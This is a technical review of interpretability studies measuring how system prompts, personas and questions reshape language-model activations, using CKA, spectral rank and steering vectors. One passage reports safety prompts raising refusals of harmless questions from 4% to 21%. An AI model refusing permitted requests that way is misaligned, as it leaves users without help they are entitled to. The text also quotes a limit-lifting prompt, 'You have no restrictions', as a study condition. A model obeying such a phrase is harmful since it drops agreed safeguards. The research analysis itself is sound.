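This stability score is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces, and it is 1 if they coincide. Saha and colleagues take its median over pairs of samples and choose a band of neighbouring layers where both the stability and the explained variance are high. They report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for the full method, against 0.22 for edits to randomly chosen features. The random edits are a control for the intervention, not for the spectrum. The gap helps to set r, but the stability score tests only the subspace. One would also have to record the gap's position in every sample to know whether the gap recurs.

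Near-ties among the first r singular values don't matter when comparing whole subspaces. Two independent random five-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected agreement of 5/4096, or about 0.1%. Subspaces computed from two bootstrap samples agree more than this even for pure noise, because the samples share about 40% of the original inputs on average.

Repeated rows also distort the spectrum. If the bootstrap draws one of 200 noise rows four times, that row has four times the energy and produces a component with about 2% of the total, while no component of the original noise had more than 0.75%. Splitting the inputs into two halves avoids both problems but leaves fewer rows in each. When the rows are tokens, all tokens from the same query should go into the same half to keep the halves independent.

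Permutation can also test for chance structure, but reordering the rows of a single difference matrix leaves all its singular values unchanged. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by placing the differences from four layers side by side, so that each row contains the differences for one pair of inputs at layers 36, 38, 42 and 48. It then shuffles the pairs separately within each layer, 1,000 times. This keeps the structure inside each layer but destroys the correspondence between layers, so the procedure tests whether the layers vary together.

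Differences in a residual stream pass this test easily because a difference present at layer 36 is still largely present at layer 38. Random noise injected before layer 36 would also align across the four layers and exceed the shuffled baseline.

Stability across inputs has the same problem. If the network turns most changes into changes along a few directions that vary little from input to input, noise carried forward through the network will have a similar leading subspace in both halves of the data, just as a prompt's changes would. High split-half agreement therefore has to be compared with the agreement between the prompt's subspace and the noise's. If the prompt's subspaces from the two halves agree at 0.9 and the prompt's subspace agrees with the noise's at 0.85, nearly all of the repeatable structure comes from the network rather than the prompt.

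## Twenty system prompts across seventeen models

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang tested whether the rank of a prompt's effect helps predict how many layers the prompt changes. They ran the same 100 queries under each of 20 system prompts on 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The baseline is an empty prompt. The others are three minimal prompts and four each for persona, format, domain and safety.

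### Centred kernel alignment

Their main measure is a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare the layers of neural networks. Let X hold the activations of one query's tokens at one layer under the baseline, with one row per token, and let Y hold the same tokens' activations under another prompt. After centring both matrices,

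CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each run, take the dot product of every pair of tokens and write the results in a square table. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 when the tokens have the same relations to one another in both runs.

Suppose a query has three tokens with activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

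| What the prompt does | CKA |
|---|---|
| Adds (5, 5) to every token | 1 |
| Rotates every token by 90 degrees | 1 |
| Doubles every token | 1 |
| Moves only the first token, from (1, 0) to (3, 0) | 0.77 |

CKA centres the activations, which removes any shift shared by all inputs. It also ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Kornblith and colleagues chose these two properties deliberately, because they wanted to compare networks that may represent the same information along different axes. But a prompt acts within a single network, where the axes are the same in both runs and later layers respond differently to a rotated activation. A prompt can therefore change the activations even when CKA is 1.

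Usama and Chang average CKA over queries and define penetration depth as the share of layers where this average is below 0.95. The table shows the results by category for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
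| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The categories overlap. The domain prompts also assign a role, and one persona prompt asks for code without explanations, which is a format instruction. Among the persona prompts, penetration ranges from 36.2% for the kindergarten teacher to 61.2% for a Shakespearean actor who must answer in iambic pentameter. Usama and Chang think penetration depends on how far the requested style is from the model's usual one. They found no significant correlation between penetration and prompt length (0.40, p = 0.505), but that p-value corresponds to a sample of only five points, one per category, so length could still matter.

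Differences between models are as large as differences between categories.

| Model | Layers | All prompts | Persona | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 18.8% | 31.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 | 20.1% | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B (Nemotron) | 32 | 59.4% | 78.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 64.2% | 81.5% | 9.1% |

The figure of 3.6% for the smallest Qwen model amounts to one layer out of 28. The highest value, 68.8%, belongs to OLMo-2-7B.

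### The threshold and short queries

Usama and Chang justify the threshold of 0.95 by comparing it with a null distribution of CKA values. They say it is about 300 standard deviations below the null mean, but with their reported mean of 0.997 and standard deviation of 0.003, the distance is (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003, or about 16 standard deviations.

Sixteen standard deviations is still a very strict criterion, which is a problem for the claim that safety prompts barely change anything. A layer with a CKA of 0.98 would be almost six standard deviations below the null and still count as unchanged. The statistical comparison between safety and minimal prompts (p = 1.000) uses penetration depth, so it can't detect changes of this size. Usama and Chang varied the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the penetration depths changed a lot, from a range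 of 0–54.5% at 0.90 to 10.3–81.8% at 0.99.

Short queries can also push CKA towards 1. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated matrices of Gaussian noise. For n rows and d columns in both, it simplifies to

d / (d + n + 1).

Twenty tokens in 4,096 dimensions give a similarity of 0.995, so two sets of pure noise would count as almost identical. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to the diagonal of the two tables, where each token is paired with itself. Those entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both runs, and with few tokens they dominate the comparison.

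Real activations are far from isotropic, which reduces the bias. For noise with an uneven covariance, the participation ratio of the covariance replaces d in the calculation. With a query of 12 tokens, a participation ratio of 10 gives 0.43 for unrelated data, and a ratio of about 250 gives 0.95. Usama and Chang's derivation uses the uncorrected formula, but they find values below 0.95 in more than half the layers of some models, so the bias can't be at its maximum there. The bias also can't easily explain the order of the categories, because every prompt accompanies the same queries. It could explain some of the variation between models, because a model whose tokens spread over more directions would have higher values for unrelated data and therefore a lower penetration depth.

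A simple check is to shuffle the tokens in one of the two runs. When Murphy and colleagues similarly shuffled brain recordings before comparing them with image-recognition networks, the ordinary score hardly changed, while the corrected one fell to zero. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which uses 25,000 rows and at most 2,048 dimensions, the corrected score for shuffled pairs was no higher than 0.00054. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) obtains nearly the same correction by permutation, without a separate formula for each similarity measure.

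### Size and rank of the change

For the spectral analysis, Usama and Chang computed the size, ‖E‖, and the entropy rank of the centred difference matrix E = Y − X at the middle layer. They correlated both quantities with penetration depth within each of the 14 smaller models.

| Quantity | Correlation with penetration depth | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.71 to 0.95 | below 0.001 |
| Entropy rank | −0.59 to −0.79 | below 0.01 |
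| Entropy rank, controlling for size | 0.11 to 0.25 | above 0.30 |

Prompts that penetrate deeper cause larger and more concentrated activation changes. But once we know the size of a change, knowing its rank doesn't detectably improve our prediction of how deeply the prompt penetrates.

The correlation with size is partly a mathematical consequence of how CKA works. Usama and Chang prove that the terms proportional to E cancel in the formula, and that for small changes

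1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖,

plus terms of higher order. Halving a small change therefore reduces the maximum loss of CKA to a quarter. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation between tokens, ‖XᵀX‖ is about ‖X‖², and CKA can't fall below 0.95 until ‖E‖ is about 16% of ‖X‖. A prompt with a smaller effect has a penetration depth of zero at such layers, whatever its spectrum.

The third row of the table shows partial correlations between rank and penetration depth, which remove the part of each that size predicts. For the rank's correlation to vanish after this adjustment, size and rank must be closely related. For example, if a model's correlations with penetration depth were 0.95 for size and −0.79 for rank, a partial correlation of 0.17 would imply a correlation of −0.86 between size and rank.

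Such a relation can arise even when prompts always act along the same number of directions. Suppose each prompt acts along one direction, and side effects such as the shift in token positions add 18 other components, each with a singular value of 1.

| Singular value of the prompt's component | Size of E | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| 30 | 30.3 | 5.7 |

The entropy rank falls from 19 to below 6 only because the prompt's component grows relative to the background. A lower rank for persona prompts than for minimal ones could therefore reflect only a larger prompt component relative to the background.

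Using the linear approximation, Usama and Chang argue that a concentrated change grows in proportion to the largest singular value of a layer's Jacobian, whereas an isotropic change grows in proportion to the much smaller average. Concentrated changes should therefore spread further than isotropic changes of the same size, but they didn't find this independent effect of rank. They suggest that real prompts may cause changes too large for a linear approximation, or that size and rank may be too closely linked in real prompts for this design to separate their effects.

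A third possibility is that the prediction depends on alignment rather than rank. A rank-one change grows at the maximum rate only if it lies along the direction that the layer amplifies most. If its direction is random, it gains on average the same energy as isotropic noise of the same size. Two prompts that cause changes of equal rank and size could therefore have very different effects at later layers, depending on the directions of those changes.

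The test also has little statistical power. The p-values are consistent with a sample of 19 prompts per model, and at that sample size a partial correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.64, so a moderately strong effect of rank is still possible. The reported partial correlations are all positive, which would mean that higher-rank changes penetrate slightly deeper than lower-rank changes of the same size, the opposite of the prediction. But the models all received the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had received different ones.

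Separating size from rank would require controlled synthetic perturbations, which Usama and Chang leave to future work. One could decompose a real difference matrix into UDVᵀ, replace the singular values in D with a flatter or steeper list that has the same sum of squares, and inject the result at the same layer. This would vary the rank while keeping the size and the available directions fixed. A second set of perturbations, with the same singular values but random directions in V, would show how much the effect depends on alignment.

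### What a probe can read and CKA cannot

Usama and Chang's main interpretation is that models "see" safety prompts but don't deeply act on them. They base this on a contrast between CKA and the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. At each layer, they subtracted the baseline activation from the activation under each of the 19 prompts for each of the 100 queries, which gave 1,900 difference vectors. The probe predicted the prompt's category from each vector. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and exceeded 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for always guessing one of the four larger categories. But CKA stayed near 1 for safety prompts.

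Centring alone could produce this contrast. Suppose a safety prompt adds the same vector to every token of every query. The probe can detect that vector easily, but CKA subtracts it before comparing the activations, so the score is exactly 1 however large the vector is. Usama and Chang's finding that safety prompts cause some of the smallest changes doesn't rule this out, because E is centred too.

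Some evidence suggests that safety prompts cause shared shifts in activations. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, added three safety prompts to 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions and examined the activation of the last input token at the top layer. In eight chat models, the prompts moved the activations in similar directions, usually with a component towards refusal. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found that the mean shift across inputs accounts for part of the change caused by other kinds of instruction.

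However, both studies measured shifts shared across inputs, while CKA removes the shift shared across the tokens of one query. If a prompt moves only the last of 12 tokens, centring removes a twelfth of the change's squared norm, and the rest still affects CKA. The shared-shift explanation therefore works only if safety prompts move all the question's tokens in roughly the same way, which none of these studies measured.

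Usama and Chang's robustness checks are at least compatible with the possibility that much of the change is a shared shift, which CKA can't detect. They report a correlation of 0.99 between CKA and Procrustes distance, which measures how closely two sets of points match after the best rotation. Procrustes distance in its usual form also removes the mean, so it would miss a shared shift too. The correlation between CKA and the plain cosine similarity of the activations was only 0.03. Usama and Chang regard cosine similarity as a negative control because it ignores relations between tokens. But without centring, it does respond to a shared shift, so the correlation might also be near zero because CKA misses much of the change. Outlier coordinates could also make the correlation low, since they dominate cosines.

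Small changes could also explain this result without a shared shift. A probe can separate tiny differences if they are consistent, but the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change. When one direction dominates, a centred change 5% as long as the activations can lower CKA by only about 0.005. Running the probe again on differences with the token mean removed would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy collapsed, the probe must have relied on the shared shift.

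The high accuracy may also be weak evidence that the shifts reflect the prompts' categories. If the cross-validation splits the 1,900 vectors at random, the same 19 prompts appear in the training and test data. The probe could then score well by matching individual prompts, because a linear classifier in a space with thousands of dimensions can sort 19 distinct shifts into almost any five groups. Researchers could check for this by assigning the prompts to random categories, or by testing the probe on prompts left out of its training data.

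Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts can substantially change the behaviour of older models with 7 billion parameters. With Meta's official safety prompt for Llama 2, compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2% in Orca-2 and from 67% to 12% in OpenChat-3.5. In Llama-2-chat, refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 21%. Usama and Chang suggest that refusing a narrow class of requests may only require a change along a single direction near the output. If so, a low penetration depth indicates where and how the prompt acts, not that its effect is weak.

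The paper's patching experiment doesn't test safety behaviour. It used ten coding questions, and there is little for a safety prompt to change in the answer to a request for a Python function. The experiment replaced the activations in the five most affected layers with those from the baseline run, did the same for the five least affected layers, and measured the change in the share of output lines that look like code. In 13 of the 14 smaller models, patching the most affected layers changed the output more. In the three largest models, the effects were above 0.42 for the most affected layers and below 0.03 for the least affected. This supports CKA as a guide to layers that matter for style and format, but we would also expect these results if patching simply has a greater effect where it replaces a larger change.

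Across all 17 models, penetration depth also correlates with how much the wording of the answers varies between prompts (0.761, p < 0.001). For the 14 smaller models, Usama and Chang report a correlation of 0.745 with p = 0.009. That p-value is consistent with 11 models; with 14, it would be about 0.002.

### Restrictive and permissive prompts

Three of the four prompts in the safety category restrict the model, while the fourth removes restrictions: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang correlated the layer-by-layer CKA profile of the restrictive prompts with that of the permissive one. The correlation averaged 0.997 over the 14 smaller models and was 0.998 in both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They conclude that the two kinds of instruction use identical pathways and change the same low-dimensional subspace.

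The profiles can't support the claim about the subspace, because they contain one number per layer and no directions. In Usama and Chang's proof, the terms proportional to E cancel, so the leading loss of CKA depends only on products of two entries of E, which don't change when E becomes −E. If the restrictive prompt changed the activations by E and the permissive prompt changed them by −E, the two profiles would therefore be nearly the same. They would also match if the prompts caused changes of similar size in unrelated directions.

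Even the claim that the same layers change needs a baseline. In the six models that Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested, the change caused by switching prompts grew almost steadily with depth and followed a similar curve in every model. Any two prompts may therefore have highly correlated profiles across layers. A correlation of 0.997 would be remarkable only if unrelated prompts, such as those for a French chef and for JSON output, had a clearly lower correlation.

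Testing whether the directions match requires comparing them directly, as *Representations in Motion* (2026) does for a related question. For each of 156 system prompts that tell a model to lie, it computes the cosine at every layer between the model's factuality direction under an honest prompt and its factuality direction under the lying prompt. Unlike CKA, this cosine changes when the direction rotates and becomes negative if the direction reverses.

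The equivalent for restrictive and permissive prompts would be the cosine between their mean shifts and the overlap between the leading directions of their centred difference matrices. Both differences subtract the same baseline run, so the comparison should include an unrelated prompt measured against that baseline, or use separate baseline runs with different neutral prompts.

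## Two instructions applied to the same text or image

Comparing the mean shifts of two prompts shows whether they move activations in the same direction on average, but not how they change the activation for each input. To describe these individual changes, Cheng and Kriegeskorte look for the simplest formula that predicts an input's activation under one instruction from its activation under another.

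The experiments used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) with three collections of short texts. They also used three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), with three collections of images. Each collection has between 1,000 and 1,920 inputs. The largest text collection has 30 stories for every combination of eight emotions and eight topics. The activations come from the last token of the full prompt, so the difference matrix has one row per text or image. There are six kinds of prompt pair, each with a different change of question.

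| Change of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open to open, different attribute | "What topic is this text about?" → "What emotion does this text express?" |
| Yes/no to yes/no, different attribute | "Is this about a career?" → "Does this text express joy?" |
| Open to yes/no, same attribute | "What emotion does this text express?" → "Does this text express joy?" |
| Yes/no to yes/no, same attribute | "Does this text express joy?" → "Does this text express sadness?" |
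| Irrelevant to open | "What is the capital of France?" → "What emotion does this text express?" |
| Irrelevant to yes/no | "What is the capital of France?" → "Does this text express joy?" |

### Five nested maps

For each layer and prompt pair, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps from the old activations to the new ones. Each type of map includes the simpler types as special cases.

| Map | New activation | What the map can do to the cloud of inputs |
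|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Move it as a whole |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turn, mirror or resize it |
| Rotation with axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Also stretch each axis by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Also mix the axes in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Also bend it |

Here x is a row vector, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is diagonal, M is any matrix and g is a small neural network. In the translation, b is the mean shift. In the other maps, a is the mean activation under the old prompt and b is the mean activation under the new one.

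They fitted the maps on four fifths of the inputs and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every input had been in a test set. If X and Y hold the test activations under the old and new prompts, a map f explains

R² = 1 − ‖Y − f(X)‖² / ‖Y − X‖²

of the change. The denominator is the total energy of the difference matrix E = Y − X, so a map that leaves the activations where they are has an R² of zero. Each map's own contribution is its R² minus that of the next simpler map. A contribution can be negative, because a more flexible map may fit the training inputs better and the test inputs worse.

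For translation, this formula leads back to the mean shift's share of energy. Adding b to every row changes the matrix by 1bᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones. All rows of 1bᵀ are the same, so it has rank one, and its only non-zero singular value is √n‖b‖. On the inputs used for fitting,

R² = n‖b‖² / ‖E‖².

In the toy matrix from the first section, this is 90%.

However, a rank-one change need not be a translation. Suppose that when the question switches from joy to sadness, the answer sets the activation along some direction to +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Activations then change by −2 for joyful stories, by +2 for sad stories, and not at all for stories with the other six emotions. The difference matrix has rank one, but if there are equally many joyful and sad stories, its mean is zero, so a translation explains none of the change. An affine map could reproduce the change if the activations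 under the joy question represent joy and sadness along separate directions.

A simple map can also cause a high-rank change. Enlarging the cloud of inputs by 10% needs only one parameter, c = 1.1, but the centred difference matrix is then a tenth of the centred activation matrix, so it has the same rank. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte call prompting a low-complexity transformation, they are therefore not claiming that its effect has low rank, since only the part explained by translation is certain to be one-dimensional.

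### How much translation explains

Translation explained the largest share of the change. The affine map added the next largest amount, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair. Cheng and Kriegeskorte plot the shares but don't tabulate them, so the order is the main quantitative result from this part of the experiment.

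Translation was most dominant in the early layers. The other maps contributed more in the middle and later layers, and most of all at the end. But the change is very small in the early layers, where its squared length was between 0.01% and 1% of that of the activations, compared with 10% to 100% at the top. An early change might also be the same for all inputs because of how the prompt is arranged. The last token of the prompt template doesn't depend on the text, and neither do the activations of an instruction placed before the text. When the last token first attends to the instruction, it therefore receives nearly the same vector for every input.

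OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in early layers than Llama3 and Qwen3 did, and more on the other maps. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama3 and Qwen3 may use a lower-dimensional "instruction code". However, the difference could come from the prompt format. Because OPT has no instruction tuning, they gave it a plain question-and-answer format and the other two a chat format. Among the vision-language models, BLIP-2 depended most on translation in late layers.

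The change between two yes/no questions depended more on rotation and affine maps than the change between other pairs did. We would expect this from the example with joy and sadness, because both questions ask for the same kind of answer and much of the shared shift cancels. Of the six kinds of change, the total was smallest when both questions concerned the same attribute and largest when switching from an irrelevant question.

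Since the order of the maps was the same everywhere, Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that it isn't an artefact of a particular pairing. But the order may not be specific to instructions, because all six kinds of pair end with a question about the text or image, and none replaces one irrelevant question with another. If translation explained just as much in that case, its large share would be a general result of exchanging one piece of text for another. Part of the shared shift could also come from a difference in length between the two questions, which moves the last token by the same number of positions for every input.

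The fitting procedure may also favour translation over the affine map. In Llama3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, translation requires 4,096 numbers and the affine map nearly 17 million, but there were at most 1,536 training inputs, too few to span the space. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the affine map by ridge regression, which pulls the entries of M towards zero. The fitted map therefore removes any part of a test activation that lies outside the training inputs' span, whereas translation keeps it. The affine map might explain more with more inputs, or with a penalty that pulls M towards the identity matrix instead.

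The nonlinear map is similarly limited because its network passes everything through 512 hidden units and so can't reproduce every affine map in 4,096 dimensions. Cheng and Kriegeskorte call the map's contribution a lower bound, so its small size is weak evidence that prompts have little nonlinear effect.

They also tested whether the maps carry over to new wordings and new inputs. In Llama3, maps fitted with a paraphrase of the question about emotion worked almost as well as maps fitted with the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this was true only in deeper layers. Changing the inputs had a larger effect. When they fitted maps for Llama3 on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained markedly less in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the passages and applied to the stories worked better. The "shared"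 shift may therefore differ somewhat between collections of inputs.

### Dimensions that two prompts have in common

X and Y now denote the centred activations under the two prompts. The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition of their cross-covariance, C = XᵀY. Cheng and Kriegeskorte count the singular values of C that exceed 1% of the largest and call this count the alignment dimensionality. It is easy to confuse with the rank of the change, which is a different quantity.

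A singular value of C is large when the inputs vary strongly along one direction under the old prompt and vary in step along some direction under the new prompt. The count therefore measures how many dimensions of variation the two prompts share. The four centred toy inputs show that this count can rise while the rank of the difference matrix falls, or the reverse.

| Activations under the old prompt | Activations under the new prompt | Alignment dimensionality | Rank of the difference |
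|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1) | the same | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, the prompt changes nothing, so all the variation remains. In the second, the new variation is unrelated to the old, so C is zero, but the difference contains both.

The emotional stories had a higher alignment dimensionality than the other text collections, and Llama3-8B tended to have the lowest of the three language models. The pattern was similar when Cheng and Kriegeskorte raised the threshold to 10%. Llama3's low count may mean that fewer dimensions of the texts are preserved when the question changes, or that one coordinate with a very large variance under both prompts raises the largest singular value and pushes the others below the threshold. The low count doesn't mean that prompts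 change Llama3's activations along fewer dimensions.

### Patching in the predicted activation

To find out which parts of the change affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model with the old question, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the output of a fitted map, and let the model answer. As an upper reference, they patched in the real activation from a run with the new question. They scored the answers by keywords and compared the distances between inputs with the distances the new task requires. In a counting task, for example, an image of two people should be closer to an image of three than to an image of ten.

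Translation cannot change these distances, because adding b to every activation leaves the difference between any two the same: (x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂. Rotation and uniform scaling, which CKA also ignores, leave the relative distances unchanged. Axis-wise scaling brought the distances somewhat closer to the new task's structure. The affine map brought them much closer, nearly recovering the new prompt's geometry, and the nonlinear map added a smaller improvement.

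Behaviour followed a different pattern, in which translation alone changed the answers substantially and each more flexible map brought them closer to the answers for the new question. Some published examples show what the maps can and can't do. The table counts the images for which the patched model reported the same number of people as it did with the real activation.

| Model and change of question | Translation | Rotation, uniform scaling | Rotation, axis-wise scaling | Affine |
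|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, "Are there people?" to "How many?" | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, capital of France to "How many?" | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Qwen3-VL, "Are there people?" to "How many?" | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

These few examples come from one layer per model, so the kinds of error matter more than the exact counts. In LLaVA's switch from detecting to counting people, adding the same vector to every image's activation produced "two", "five", "four" and "one" for different images. Since the vector was the same each time, the different numbers must come from what the activation already held about each image, or from the image's own tokens, which later layers can still access. When the old question was about the capital of France, translation changed the answer from "Paris" to "two" whatever the image showed, so it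 supplied the right kind of answer but not the count itself. In Qwen3-VL, translation only changed the wording, and the model still answered "yes".

Rotation with uniform scaling gave the right number in most of LLaVA's cases, including those that began with the question about France. This transformation leaves the relative distances between images unchanged, so better distances can't explain the improvement. More likely, later layers use particular directions for counting, and the rotation places the differences between images along those directions. Recovering the behaviour therefore doesn't require recovering the target geometry, at least in these cases.

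Explained variance is a poor measure of importance for the same reason. Suppose a new question moves every input by 10 along a direction that sets the answer format, and by +1 or −1 along a direction that determines the answer. The translation shared by all inputs explains 100/101, or 99%, of the squared change, but the correct answer depends entirely on the other 1%. If the changes aren't centred first, keeping only enough directions to explain 95% of them would discard the information about individual inputs.

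### How well the mean shift represents individual inputs

Steering with a constant vector assumes that the mean shift describes most inputs well. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this assumption for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. One behaviour was a preference for small immediate rewards, such as 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week. Braun used 250 multiple-choice questions per behaviour and appended to each question, in turn, the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that doesn't. The steering vector was the average difference between the two answers' layer 13 activations at the answer token.

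Adding this vector made the matching answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of new questions. That proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences had a higher average cosine similarity with the steering vector.

The lengths of the differences indicate how much of the change a translation could explain. If the individual differences are on average M times as long as the mean shift, the mean shift holds at most 1/M² of the energy. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, M was about 2, so the mean shift held at most about a quarter of the energy. For the hardest, M was more than 4, so it held at most about 6%. Even for the easiest behaviours, then, most of the energy is in changes that differ between questions.

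Some of this variation probably comes from the answer letters. When the matching answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others, the letters' contribution to the difference changes sign, so it cancels in the mean but lengthens every individual difference.

Differences caused by instructions were more uniform. Braun also placed instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour before the question and left out the answer. The mean of only ten such differences then had a cosine above 0.95 with the mean of all of them for most behaviours. If m is the mean shift's share of the energy, averaging ten inputs leaves a tenth of the individual variation, and the squared cosine is roughly

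m / (m + (1 − m)/10).

A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to m = 0.48, so the shared shift accounted for at least about half of the energy. This is consistent with the large share that Cheng and Kriegeskorte attribute to translation in a different model with different instructions.

However, more uniform differences did not make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts, with and without instructions, examples and a given answer. None was clearly best, and the vectors from each moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern, in which steering worked on average but often had the opposite effect. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, although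 they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

The test questions always used the format of the simplest prompt type, which may have put the instruction-based vectors at a disadvantage. Still, agreement among the differences measures how well one vector summarises the inputs it came from. A vector can summarise those inputs well without changing the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### Adding a persona to a task

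Many prompts combine two instructions, such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". If each instruction caused a fixed shift in the activations and the two shifts added up, the shifts for many combinations would span few dimensions. For example, 8 personas and 6 tasks make 48 combinations, but their shifts would span at most 8 + 6 = 14 dimensions.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested this additivity with four prompts for each combination of persona and task. One has a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person") and a neutral task, one changes only the persona, one changes only the task, and one changes both. Subtracting the neutral prompt's activation from those of the other three gives a persona shift Δ_X, a task shift Δ_Y and a joint shift Δ_XY. The interaction between persona and task is Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y.

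In layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the shift caused by a persona and a task together was compared with the sum of their separate shifts at the last prompt token. The median cosine between the two was 0.874 for 12 combinations of famous personas and short tasks, and 0.818 for 48 combinations with personas described in several sentences. At a cosine of 0.818, about a third of the joint shift's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum (1 − 0.818² = 0.33), so the interaction is substantial.

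All the shifts are measured from the same neutral activation, which can inflate these cosines. If the four activations were unrelated and equally variable, the cosine between the joint shift and the sum would still be 2/√12, or 0.58, and the cosine between the persona and task shifts would be 0.5. Xu measured a persona-task cosine of only 0.17 for the 48 combinations, so the shared baseline probably explains only a small part of the agreement.

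To test whether the interaction affects the output, Xu kept the full prompt but replaced the activation at one layer and token with the additive prediction. Xu then measured the change in next-token probabilities over ten tokens using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the original and altered probabilities are identical. The table gives the medians for the 12 combinations in Gemma.

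| Layer | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

Xu concludes that persona and task combine almost additively in the early and middle layers, close to the start of the answer. Two Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern. But the persona text was still in the prompt, so later layers could attend to it again and correct an error introduced at layer 6. Low divergence in early layers may mean that the additive prediction is accurate, or only that changing a single activation there has little effect. Replacing the same activation with the one from the neutral prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

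A related experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Xu generated 80 tokens for 24 combinations and looked for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. These words appeared in 16 of the 24 original answers, in 14 after the additive replacement, and in 15 when Xu instead subtracted the persona shift altogether. When Xu removed the persona's text, they appeared in only one. The persona affected the answer mostly through attention to its text, so the test couldn't show whether the additive prediction was right.

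Xu also tried to use the shifts in place of the text. With a neutral persona in the prompt, the median divergence from the answers under the real persona was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 lowered it to 2.84. Inserting the exact activation from the real prompt lowered it only to 2.64, a reduction of 13%. Repeating the additive replacement at up to nine layers lowered it to 2.81 at best.

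In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's examples, by contrast, one activation was often enough to change the answer to a counting question. Those answers are very short, and the information about the image is available under both questions. A persona has to influence word after word, and the model attends to the prompt again at each new token. A spectrum computed at the last prompt token can therefore miss most of what a persona prompt does to a longer answer, even if the change at that token is simple. *Steer Like the LLM* accordingly drops the assumption of one constant shift and trains a steering method to imitate prompts using a separate coefficient for each token position.

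## How much a chat template changes the measured rank

A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. It has almost no content of its own, unlike personas and questions, whose content we expect to change a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software inserts these markers into the conversation before the model processes it, and that every stage that turns a base model into a chat model relies on them. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, normally receives its input without them.

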